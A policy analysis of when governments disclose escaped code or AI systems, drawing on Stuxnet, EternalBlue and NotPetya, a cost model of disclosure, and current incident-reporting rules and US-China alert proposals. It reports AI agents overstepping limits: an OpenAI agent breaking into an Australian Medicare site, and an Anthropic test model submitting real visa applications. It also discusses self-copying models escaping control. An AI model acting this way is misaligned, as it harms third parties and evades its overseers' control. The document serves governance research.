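The security company VirusBlokAda first reported the worm on 17 June 2010. By 29 September, Symantec, another security company, had counted about 100,000 infected machines with addresses in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the machines were in Iran. Symantec could count only machines that contacted the worm's control servers, so the true number was probably higher. The journalist Kim Zetter put it in the "millions" in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational*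 (2026), but said that nobody knows the exact number.

The fullest account of what the US government knew about Stuxnet is a June 2012 New York Times article based on interviews with participants. D'Ascanio (2015) reprinted long extracts in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case on the law of war. According to the article, the United States and Israel developed the worm together, and it escaped when an engineer at Natanz connected his computer to the centrifuges and later to the internet. Officials blamed a coding error. One told President Obama that the Israelis had probably modified the code, adding "we don't know if we were part of that activity."

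Other evidence suggests that the escape was more complicated. Zetter said that the attackers had added too many ways for the worm to spread. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran, so one engineer's laptop can't explain them all. The designers had also built in limits, such as making the worm delete itself from a USB stick after infecting three machines, but it still got out. A government may therefore have to decide what to tell others before it knows how its own code escaped.

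Obama met his advisers within days. Vice President Joe Biden and the CIA director, Leon Panetta, attended, according to the Atlantic Council's extract from the same article. Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" The officials told him they weren't sure how much Iran knew about the code, and that it was still causing trouble at the plant. He ordered the attacks to continue. The published extracts describe a debate about whether the operation could survive, but no discussion of warning the owners of infected computers elsewhere.

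According to the article, a new version of the worm then disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges. The timing is doubtful because the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group whose report D'Ascanio also reprinted, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, months before the worm became public.

This account of the meeting depends on anonymous officials. The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama ordered Stuxnet cyberattack, reports say. Did it leave US vulnerable?* says that administration officials separately confirmed the account's main points to the Washington Post. But no country had admitted responsibility by 2016, when Vice published a history of the worm.

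### Why silence cost so little

Outsiders did much of the containment without any help from the worm's makers. In its dossier, Symantec gives the dates:

| Date (2010) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | VirusBlokAda reported the worm |
| 16 July | Verisign revoked a stolen certificate that made part of the worm look legitimate |
| 20 July | Symantec began monitoring traffic to the control servers |
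| 2 August | Microsoft fixed the flaw that let the worm spread by USB stick |
| 6 August | Symantec reported that the worm could alter industrial controllers |
| 22 August | New infections in Iran disappeared from Symantec's data, probably because Iran had blocked the connections |

Defenders also redirected the worm's two control addresses, which had pointed to servers in Malaysia and Denmark. The United States got all of this without asking for it or admitting anything. Iran, which had the most infections, apparently cut its machines off from the control servers on its own.

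Stuxnet's makers also had less to fear from its spread than an AI developer would. Stuxnet attacked only one arrangement of industrial equipment, and Zetter testified that it did not damage other systems. The version that Symantec examined was programmed to stop infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. If its makers trusted those limits, they could expect the problem to shrink without foreign help.

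Because the worm's makers stayed silent, engineers around the world had to work out whether it threatened their own factories, something the makers already knew. SecurityWeek reported that the worm also reached the American oil company Chevron, which found and dealt with it in 2010 without any damage. A Chevron manager, Mark Koelmel, said he doubted that the US government "even realized how far it had spread."

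One part of the US government, the Department of Homeland Security, did issue warnings about Stuxnet. It started analysing the worm in July 2010, briefed dozens of organisations and published several advisories on how to detect and remove it, according to *Statement for the Record* (McGurk, 2010). McGurk, a department official, told a Senate committee that November that his staff did not know which industrial process the worm was meant to attack. The warnings did not identify the worm's origin, and the department issued them after private researchers had already made the worm public.

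The department may not have known where the code came from. A 2011 NPR report raised the possibility that department staff had spent a year analysing code written by another American agency. A former intelligence official told NPR that a cyberweapon would probably be so secret that the department "wouldn't even know about it." Greg Schaffer, a senior department official, said it was up to the agencies with an offensive mission to decide whether to share their work.

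Because of this kind of secrecy, a national response team in an AI emergency could honestly tell its foreign counterparts that it didn't know where a system came from, even though another agency of the same government knew. If the truth came out, those counterparts would have little reason to believe the team's next message.

### EternalBlue: a private warning to Microsoft

The National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, used a tool called EternalBlue to break into Windows computers for more than five years. The tool's history comes mostly from former officials who spoke to the Washington Post in May 2017, in an article the Daily Herald reprinted as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. One former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite." Some officials discussed whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft,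 but the intelligence it produced was too good to give up.

They knew the flaw also endangered the United States. The same former employee said that if a target discovered the tool and used it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would be vulnerable." Despite this risk, the agency went years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

This changed after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen hacking tools in August 2016. After a debate, Obama administration officials decided that the NSA would alert the companies whose products the tools attacked. The former officials gave no date for the warning to Microsoft, but it came early enough for the company to release a fix in March 2017. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after the fix, and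 that attackers used a modified version a month after that.

The WannaCry attack began on 12 May 2017. It encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Interior Ministry in Russia and tax offices in Brazil, and reached at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017).

Of the three cases, this one is the closest to the argument for early disclosure. The NSA could not repair Windows itself, so it told Microsoft, the one organisation whose help it needed. Microsoft could send a repair to computers in every country without asking their governments. The warning gave users about two months to protect themselves before the attack. Critics asked what would have happened if the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in 2014, or when Microsoft had no fix ready.

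It is less clear that need persuaded the government to disclose the flaw. A former senior official told the Post that the tools' intelligence value was already "degraded" by the time of the debate. The theft made silence more dangerous and the secret less valuable at the same time, so this case can't show which mattered more. Without a theft, the agency might have kept the flaw to itself for another five years.

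An escaped AI model would also no longer be fully secret, since anyone who found a copy could study it. A warning about a Windows flaw only helps computer owners protect themselves, but a host state warned of an advanced model on one of its servers might decide to keep it. The originating state would have to weigh that risk before revealing the model's location.

### What the private warning left out

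The NSA's disclosure was also much narrower than host states would need. The agency told only one American company, Microsoft. It made no public admission and did not answer the Post's questions even after WannaCry. Microsoft could release the fix without action by any foreign government.

Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, thought that telling Microsoft about the flaw had worked as intended, but that a senior official should also have told the world how serious it was. An ordinary software update doesn't look urgent to people who don't know that outsiders have a spy agency's tool for exploiting the flaw.

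A public warning from the NSA might still have had limited effect, because some WannaCry victims would probably have ignored it. The tool's publication in April was already a prominent warning, but many owners still hadn't installed the fix a month later, as had also happened with Conficker.

The US government's public silence didn't protect the agency from blame, and it left Microsoft and Russia to give the first public explanation. Two days after the attack began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, criticised the US government for stockpiling software flaws and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, then cited Microsoft when he said that the virus came from American intelligence and that Russia had nothing to do with it.

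American computers mostly escaped because, according to the Post, the US military and many other institutions had replaced or updated the most vulnerable software since the NSA first used the tool. A government that delays disclosure may be able to protect its own machines in the meantime, which weakens its selfish reason to hurry. Protecting machines at home would help less against an AI system that could return from any country.

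### NotPetya: Russia denies it

NotPetya appeared in June 2017. It wiped government and business computers in Ukraine and then spread around the world, according to DW's *UK, US blame Russia for 'NotPetya' cyberattack* (2018), which put the cost to organisations at hundreds of millions of dollars.

On 15 February 2018 the British government publicly blamed the Russian military for the attack, and the United States followed within hours. The White House called it a "reckless and indiscriminate cyberattack" (Fortune, 2018). The Russian president's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, rejected the accusation as "unsubstantiated and groundless" (The Daily Star, *UK blames Russia*). Russia also pointed out that its own businesses were among the victims.

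If Britain and the United States were right to blame Russia, it had strong reasons not to warn the victims. A warning would have meant admitting an attack on a neighbouring country, and it would have helped Ukraine repair the damage. The published accusations don't establish whether the attackers wanted the code to leave Ukraine. DW and The Daily Star both report that it spread globally, but the White House called the attack "reckless", which suggests indifference more than a plan. There is no sign that Russia sought outside help to stop the spread.

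Nearly eight months passed between the attack and the accusations. Fortune called the public statements unusual because it is normally hard to establish who is behind a cyberattack. A government that expects months of uncertainty can reasonably hope to avoid blame until an emergency is over. A self-copying AI system could do most of its spreading before investigators had enough evidence to accuse anyone.

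Peskov's flat denial was also unusual. *#SorryNotSorry*, a study of how states respond to such accusations, finds that states typically neither confirm nor deny them. They refuse to comment, or they issue statements that only sound like denials. The American response to Stuxnet fits this pattern. The study argues that this ambiguity helps keep a crisis stable while leaving open the possibility that the state was responsible. During an AI incident, however, the same ambiguity would add to the risk of mistaken retaliation.

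### How the cases compare

| | Stuxnet | EternalBlue | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the release deliberate? | Yes, but not the spread beyond its target | No, somebody stole the tool | Yes, according to Britain and the US; the worldwide spread may not have been |
| Harm at home | Little; Chevron reported no damage | Serious risk to the US military and other Windows users | Some Russian businesses affected |
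| Need for outside help | Low, because the worm had built-in limits and others were already fighting it | High, because only Microsoft could repair Windows | Low for a government that wanted the attack to succeed |
| Chance of being identified | Uncertain; analysis of the code named nobody, but some experts soon suspected the US | High once the thieves began publishing | Substantial, but the public accusation took months |
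| What the government did | Kept its role secret | Warned one company privately | Denied responsibility |

The government disclosed something only in the EternalBlue case, where it faced serious harm at home and couldn't fix the problem itself. That is what we would expect if governments disclose out of self-interest. But EternalBlue differs from the other cases in every row, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the government disclosed because it needed help or because it expected to be exposed.

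The help needed could also come from a single partner, since Microsoft could help everyone by changing one product. A spreading AI system might instead require thousands of hosting firms and more than 100 governments to each act. The originating state would then need more help, but would have to share its secret far more widely to get it. None of the three cases shows what a government does in that position.

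Stuxnet is the strongest evidence against expecting a government to admit an accident. Its makers did not intend it to spread worldwide, and they learned early that it had escaped. They still said nothing, partly because they could rely on others to clean it up. A state developing frontier AI might also stay silent if its system escaped, since security companies and hosting firms would look for the system whether or not the state admitted the escape. Staying silent would be much riskier if the copies had no expiry date and could change their methods.

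### Secret weapons and laboratory accidents

The reasons governments keep a weapon secret may not apply to an accident. According to War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, American officials call an operation clandestine when the attacker hides what it is doing, usually to preserve surprise, and covert when it hides who is responsible.

The United States wanted to hide both where Stuxnet came from and how to find it. The worm escaped while the attacks on Natanz were still going on, so a full warning would have shown Iran how to stop them. A company that accidentally loses control of an AI model has no attack to protect. Its government might still want to hide where the model came from, but it would lose less by telling others how to find the copies than the United States would have.

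Admitting a laboratory accident also wouldn't give other countries the same grounds for retaliation as admitting a deliberate attack. The United States would have been admitting sabotage against Iran, and Russia an attack on Ukraine. After an accident, a government would be admitting that a company was careless and perhaps that officials supervised it badly, which is embarrassing and could be expensive. OpenAI, which had no such operation to hide, announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection.

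These differences suggest that governments would be more open about an AI accident than they were about Stuxnet or NotPetya, though how much more would depend on what the model was for. If an intelligence agency was using it to break into foreign networks, or the armed forces were preparing to, an escape would closely resemble Stuxnet. Officials would again ask whether the programme could survive, and the people responsible for warning others might again be left out of the discussion. If the model was also a commercial product, part of the government would want to warn the model's customers while another part would want to protect a weapon.

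### What three cases can support

In all three cases, the government did not publicly admit at the time that the code was its own. This shows that governments don't always disclose when their code spreads, but three cases are far too few to estimate how often they do. Even if governments admitted it half the time, and the cases were independent, there would be a one in eight chance of seeing no admission in all three.

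The cases aren't independent, either. Two involve the same government and spy agency, since the NSA also worked on Stuxnet, according to the Times. NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue.

These cases are also unrepresentative. They are famous because the code spread widely, outsiders analysed it, and officials talked or other governments made accusations. If a government quickly warned a foreign partner and the two stopped the spread together, neither would have much reason to publicise it. The NSA's warning to Microsoft might have stayed secret if WannaCry hadn't prompted former officials to talk to reporters.

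## Deciding when to disclose

The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after the tool had been stolen. A government whose laboratory has lost control of an AI system might also put off telling anyone, hoping to contain the system first. Waiting would sometimes be the better choice for that government, and a simple model helps show when.

### A model of the choice

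Suppose the government can either disclose now, or try to contain the system alone and disclose only if that fails. The decision depends on seven quantities:

- *p* is the chance that it contains the system alone.
- *D* is what disclosure costs it in blame, claims for damages and lost secrets.
- *H*₀ is the total harm worldwide if foreign help starts now.
- *H*₁ is the total harm if foreign help starts after the delay.
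- *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the originating state.
- *q* is the chance that others find out about the concealment.
- *P* is the penalty the state pays if they do.

A government that discloses now pays the cost of disclosure and its share of the smaller harm:

*D* + *s* × *H*₀

A government that tries alone might succeed, in which case it suffers only its share of the smaller harm. If it fails, it has to disclose anyway, after the harm has grown. Either way it risks exposure. Its expected cost is:

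*p* × *s* × *H*₀ + (1 − *p*) × (*D* + *s* × *H*₁) + *q* × *P*

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that disclosing now is better when:

(1 − *p*) × *s* × (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + *q* × *P* > *p* × *D*

The left side is what the government risks by waiting, which is the extra harm if the attempt fails plus the expected penalty for concealment. The right side is what it hopes to avoid by waiting. *D* is multiplied by *p* because a failed attempt only postpones the downsides of disclosure.

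Solving for *p* gives a break-even chance of success. Below it, the government does better to disclose:

*p* = (*s* × (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + *q* × *P*) / (*s* × (*H*₁ − *H*₀) + *D*)

This model is a big simplification. It assumes that a government that succeeds alone suffers no more harm than one that gets help immediately, which makes secrecy look better than it probably is. It treats disclosure as all or nothing, although a confidential warning would have smaller downsides than a public one. It also assumes that officials can estimate these quantities, and mostly they can't. But it shows which facts matter and whether each one favors disclosure or secrecy.

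### A worked example

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the originating state loses 100 by disclosing and faces a penalty of 50 for concealment, with a 30% chance of exposure. The harm is 20 if help starts now and 160 if it starts after the system has doubled three times. The state bears a quarter of the harm.

| Chance of success alone | State's share of the harm | Expected cost of waiting | Expected saving from waiting | Better choice |
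|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 17.5 + 15 = 32.5 | 50 | Try alone |
| 20% | 25% | 28 + 15 = 43 | 20 | Disclose now |
| 50% | 100% | 70 + 15 = 85 | 50 | Disclose now |

In the first two rows, the break-even chance of containing the system alone is about 37%. A government that puts its chance at 50% does better to stay quiet, while one that puts it at 20% does better to ask for help.

In the last row, the government counts harm to everyone as its own, and the break-even rises to about 65%. Between 37% and 65%, other countries would want a warning, but the originating state has no selfish reason to give one. In the first row, waiting leaves that state better off by 17.5 on average and everyone else worse off by 52.5.

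Some of the assumptions make secrecy look better than it is. A government that fails and then asks for help will have to say when the system escaped, because its partners need the date to trace copies, and they will then know that it waited. If failure always exposes the delay, and success still leaves a 30% chance of exposure, the break-even rises from 37% to 50%.

The model also leaves out the danger that another country mistakes the system for an attack. American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Even a small risk of this kind can change the decision. If waiting added a 1% chance of a clash that cost the originating state 2,000, the expected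 cost of waiting in the first row would rise by 20, to 52.5, making disclosure the better choice.

### Why a state may ask too late

A government is likely to feel most confident that it can contain the system alone at the start, when it knows of few copies and most are within its borders. Foreign help could also do the most good then. By the time officials accept that they need help, the number of copies may have doubled several times.

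Deciding in small steps makes this worse. Suppose officials decide only whether to wait for one more doubling, and the chance of exposure is 10% each time because the wait is shorter. The other numbers stay the same, and the officials' confidence falls as the system spreads.

| Harm if help starts now | Officials' chance of success before the next doubling | Break-even chance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
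| 20 | 50% | 10% | Wait |
| 40 | 35% | 14% | Wait |
| 80 | 20% | 21% | Disclose |

Each decision is reasonable given what the officials believe. But the harm has quadrupled by the time they disclose, and three-quarters of the increase falls on other countries. If the system spread as fast as the Toronto worm did at first, the harm would quadruple in two and a half days.

The officials may also be wrong about their chances. They can count only the copies they have found, and the true number is probably higher. Even on its own computers, OpenAI overlooked a running version of its model for six days.

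One remedy is to set the trigger in advance, so that nobody has to estimate *p* during a crisis. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Two are especially relevant. The first is whether weights have been stolen or have escaped, or a developer has lost control, which warrants immediate escalation even if nobody has been hurt. The second is whether containment needs help from other countries.

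They give three conditions that together justify acting before any harm is confirmed: there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage. They follow the example of the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even one case of smallpox. A self-copying system could easily meet all three conditions.

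The framework's criteria gave uneven results when applied to ten incidents. A state-sponsored hacking campaign qualified for immediate escalation, but a case of an autonomous agent working against its instructions fell into the lower "alert" category. A fixed trigger can also cause false alarms, and if a government sends several, its partners may stop responding.

The same delay could affect the institutions themselves. Chatham House (2026) suggests that rapid progress on governing AI may come only once inaction harms governments and companies too much for them to ignore, perhaps after a loss of control. Waiting until then would mean designing the warning system during the emergency it was meant for.

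### If help fails or a rival exploits the warning

Foreign help might not achieve much, which in the model would narrow the gap between *H*₀ and *H*₁. If early help prevents only half as much harm as in the example, the break-even falls from 37% to 28%. If it prevents none, the only remaining reason to disclose is the fear of exposure, and the break-even is 15%.

The record of botnet takedowns supports a position between those extremes. Hosting firms switched off 221 of Avalanche's servers, but of the more than 170 countries with PlugX infections, only 10 went through with the removals. Partial cooperation helps less against an AI system that can spread again from one surviving copy. But a country that can't remove its copies can still use a warning to protect its hospitals and power grid.

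A rival might also exploit the warning by keeping a copy of the model, studying the flaws the system used, or publicising the accident to embarrass the sender. These losses belong in *D*. If they doubled *D* to 200, the break-even would fall to 21%.

A state weighing disclosure should count only the losses that silence would have prevented. If a copy is already running in a rival's data centre, the rival's engineers may find it without being told. A narrower warning also gives away less. But a state that is far ahead could reasonably decide that telling a rival where to find its best model is worse than another week of spread. The argument from need may then fail for that rival, even if it still holds for everyone else.

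### If the government doesn't know

The argument assumes that officials know about the escape. They may not, because the developer first faces a similar decision about whether to tell them, and it bears a much smaller share of the harm. If that share is 5% and the other numbers are unchanged, the developer's break-even is only 21%.

A case in Australia shows that a foreign government can go nearly three months without being told of a break-in by an AI agent. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs, but did not email the responsible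 agency, Services Australia, until 10 September.

OpenAI took up to eight weeks to notice the incident and then about four more to report it. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or kept any access to the server, so disclosure was less urgent than it would be with a spreading system. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive and questioned why the company had taken so long, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The incident also strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the government may introduce in 2027.

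Legal duties can make a developer report a problem sooner, but only if the developer has noticed it. Somani and colleagues also want governments to set up disclosure channels for developers' employees and to protect whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model has escaped could then tell officials even if managers preferred to wait.

Officials may also know about the escape but not whether any copies are abroad, and they can allow for that uncertainty. Suppose they have a 90% chance of removing every copy at home, have no chance of removing one abroad, and think it 40% likely that there are none abroad. Their overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, which is just below the break-even in the example, so they would do better to disclose even though they have found no copies abroad. If they thought it 50% likely that there were none abroad, their chance of success would be 45%, and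 they would do better to wait.

A government in this position could begin with a tentative warning that a model may have escaped. This should do less damage than a full disclosure, and partners could start checking their machines. But the warning would embarrass the government if the model turned out never to have left the laboratory.

### What developers have to report

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed such laws. The rules define an incident differently, and for an escaped AI system the definition matters even more than the reporting deadline.

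*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that California's SB 53 shortens its usual 15-day reporting deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the law's four types of reportable incident require actual harm, so stolen weights and loss of control count only after someone has been hurt or something comparable has happened. The fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

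Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use the same definition. They object that a developer often can't tell whether an incident meets the conditions until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to start that investigation. A system could copy itself through several countries without injuring anyone, and its developer might have no duty under these laws to tell the state until the best time to ask for help had passed.

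The European rules are broader. Developers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code treats the escape or theft of a model's weights as a serious incident in itself. Signatories must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and provide updates until they have resolved the problem, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, adds that the Code covers a model's whole life, including the time before release, but that signing it is voluntary.

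The Act itself is less clear about testing, which Küsters thought it exempted. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer that breaks the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. For a large company, that adds substantially to *P*.

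The table shows how far a system could spread before each deadline. The last two columns are new calculations that start with one copy and count time from the escape. Their figures would be higher if the developer noticed the escape late. The New York figure comes from *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a Geneva policy centre.

| Rule | Deadline | Copies if they double every 30 hours | Copies if they double every week |
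|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| EU Code of Practice, most severe incidents | 2 days | 3 | 1.2 |
| New York | About 72 hours | 5 | 1.3 |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | About 4,100 | 4.4 |

A 15-day deadline is useless for a system that spreads quickly, though tolerable for a slow one. The 4,100 figure isn't a forecast, and neither are the earlier growth figures.

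The US federal government is still working out its own rules. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to use a practice form, and when that failed to load it found the real one. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents.

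Reporting duties elsewhere are often weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, of which 19 stated no consequence for failing to report. None created a binding duty to report a near miss. India has one of the shortest deadlines, requiring certain cyber incidents, including AI-assisted attacks, to be reported within six hours.

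Reports under these duties mainly go to the authorities in the developer's own country or market, so warning host states would take a further step. The EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement, and Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision. The agreement would have to be in place before the incident.

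### Proposals for warning other governments

The most important current proposal is between the United States and China. In September 2026, the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that after a summit in Washington later that week, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents. They also planned a dialogue on AI for November.

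Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments should each be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving their own models. That is close to early disclosure by an originating state. But by 17 November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the warning channel, what they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold, the originating state can still delay disclosure by deciding that an incident isn't serious enough yet.

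Researchers had been asking for a channel like this for a while. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, looked to older crisis hotlines for a model. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, explain why the existing hotlines wouldn't be enough. Chinese officials didn't answer American calls after the bombing of China's Belgrade embassy in 1999 or after a collision between military aircraft in 2001. The defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and an AI system that doubled every 30 hours would triple in that time.

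Karson and Koh propose a voluntary channel run by civilian agencies, with technical staff on both sides. It would cover loss of control, stolen models and unintended effects across borders. Officials would use it to share facts about an incident without arguing over who was to blame. They would also use it for routine messages, so that it still worked when they needed it.

The design keeps *D* low because a government could ask for help without negotiating over responsibility at the same time. The two subjects would be hard to separate in practice, though. If Washington told Beijing which addresses an escaped model had first contacted, Beijing would have a good idea where the model came from.

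Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would instead build on the two countries' regular talks about military safety at sea. They argue that such talks survive when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some benefit. Both proposals involve only two governments. Copies of an AI system could end up in any country with the right hardware, and neither proposal would help with copies outside those two countries.

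### Who has made the argument from need

Several authors have made parts of this argument, but few seem to have made it in full. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* argues more generally that governments may be unable to protect their own citizens from AI risks unless they cooperate. Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both doubted that one country could contain a major incident alone.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a companion to the work by Gomez and colleagues, comes closer, arguing that escalation has to happen early enough for countries to contain an incident together. But this is advice about designing a good trigger, and it doesn't explain why a government with something to hide would use it.

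The more common argument rests on shared interest. Goldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, thinks neither Washington nor Beijing wants to be responsible for an avoidable disaster, and compares this with Cold War arms control. Karson and Koh similarly expect a channel to last if both governments think they benefit from it.

A shared interest gives both countries a reason to set up a channel, but a weaker reason to use it when one of them has an accident, because the country that discloses bears *D* and the others get much of the benefit. The argument from need is meant to explain why that country would disclose anyway. In the worked example, the argument succeeds only when the country doubts that it can cope alone.

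### What to arrange beforehand

Governments can change the terms of the model before anything escapes. The table changes one thing at a time in the worked example. A higher break-even means a government has a selfish reason to disclose in more situations.

| Arrangement | Illustrative change | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 37% |
| Limits on liability for early disclosure | *D* falls from 100 to 60 | 53% |
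| Reporting duties that make secrets harder to keep | *q* rises from 0.3 to 0.6 | 48% |
| Agreed help that works best at the start | *H*₀ falls from 20 to 10 | 38% |
| Standing contacts that make help faster whenever it starts | *H*₀ and *H*₁ both halve | 28% |

Limits on liability have one of the largest effects on when developers and governments disclose. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends testing safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly from some of the consequences. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise found that reporting systems may work better when reporters have a shared interest in the risk or get this kind of protection. Governments could make a similar promise to one another, for example by capping claims against a state that gives warning within a day of learning about an escape.

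The cap should apply only to states that warn in time. If an originating state cares about harm abroad partly because it could face claims for damages, forgiving those claims unconditionally lowers *s* as well as *D*. A state that would never have to pay has less reason to hurry or to supervise its laboratories properly.

Reporting duties work partly by increasing the number of people who know about an escape. Once a developer has filed a report, its government can't plausibly claim ignorance, and more officials could reveal a cover-up. The duties also make the government start considering disclosure earlier, before the number of copies has grown. For this, they would have to cover escapes that haven't hurt anyone and models still in testing, as GovAI recommends.

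Agreed help means that partners have already decided what they will do when a warning arrives. A cloud company might have a contract that lets it isolate suspicious machines, and a government might have identified the law that allows it to order their isolation. These arrangements are worth settling early because the criminal justice channels used against Avalanche may not cover an accident. Agreed help hardly changes the break-even in the table, but it halves the harm when a government discloses promptly.

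Standing contacts would have helped in Australia. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it about 36 hours later, by which time a system that doubled every 30 hours would have more than doubled. Nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the warning.

Yet in the model, contacts that speed up help also make waiting less harmful, because the originating state can expect a quick rescue if its own attempt fails. That is why the break-even falls to 28%, although the harm halves whether the state discloses early or late. The state's loss from disclosing would have to fall from 100 to about 70 to bring the break-even back to 37%. A private call to an official the caller already knows might achieve this, if both governments had agreed beforehand what the recipient could do with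 the information.
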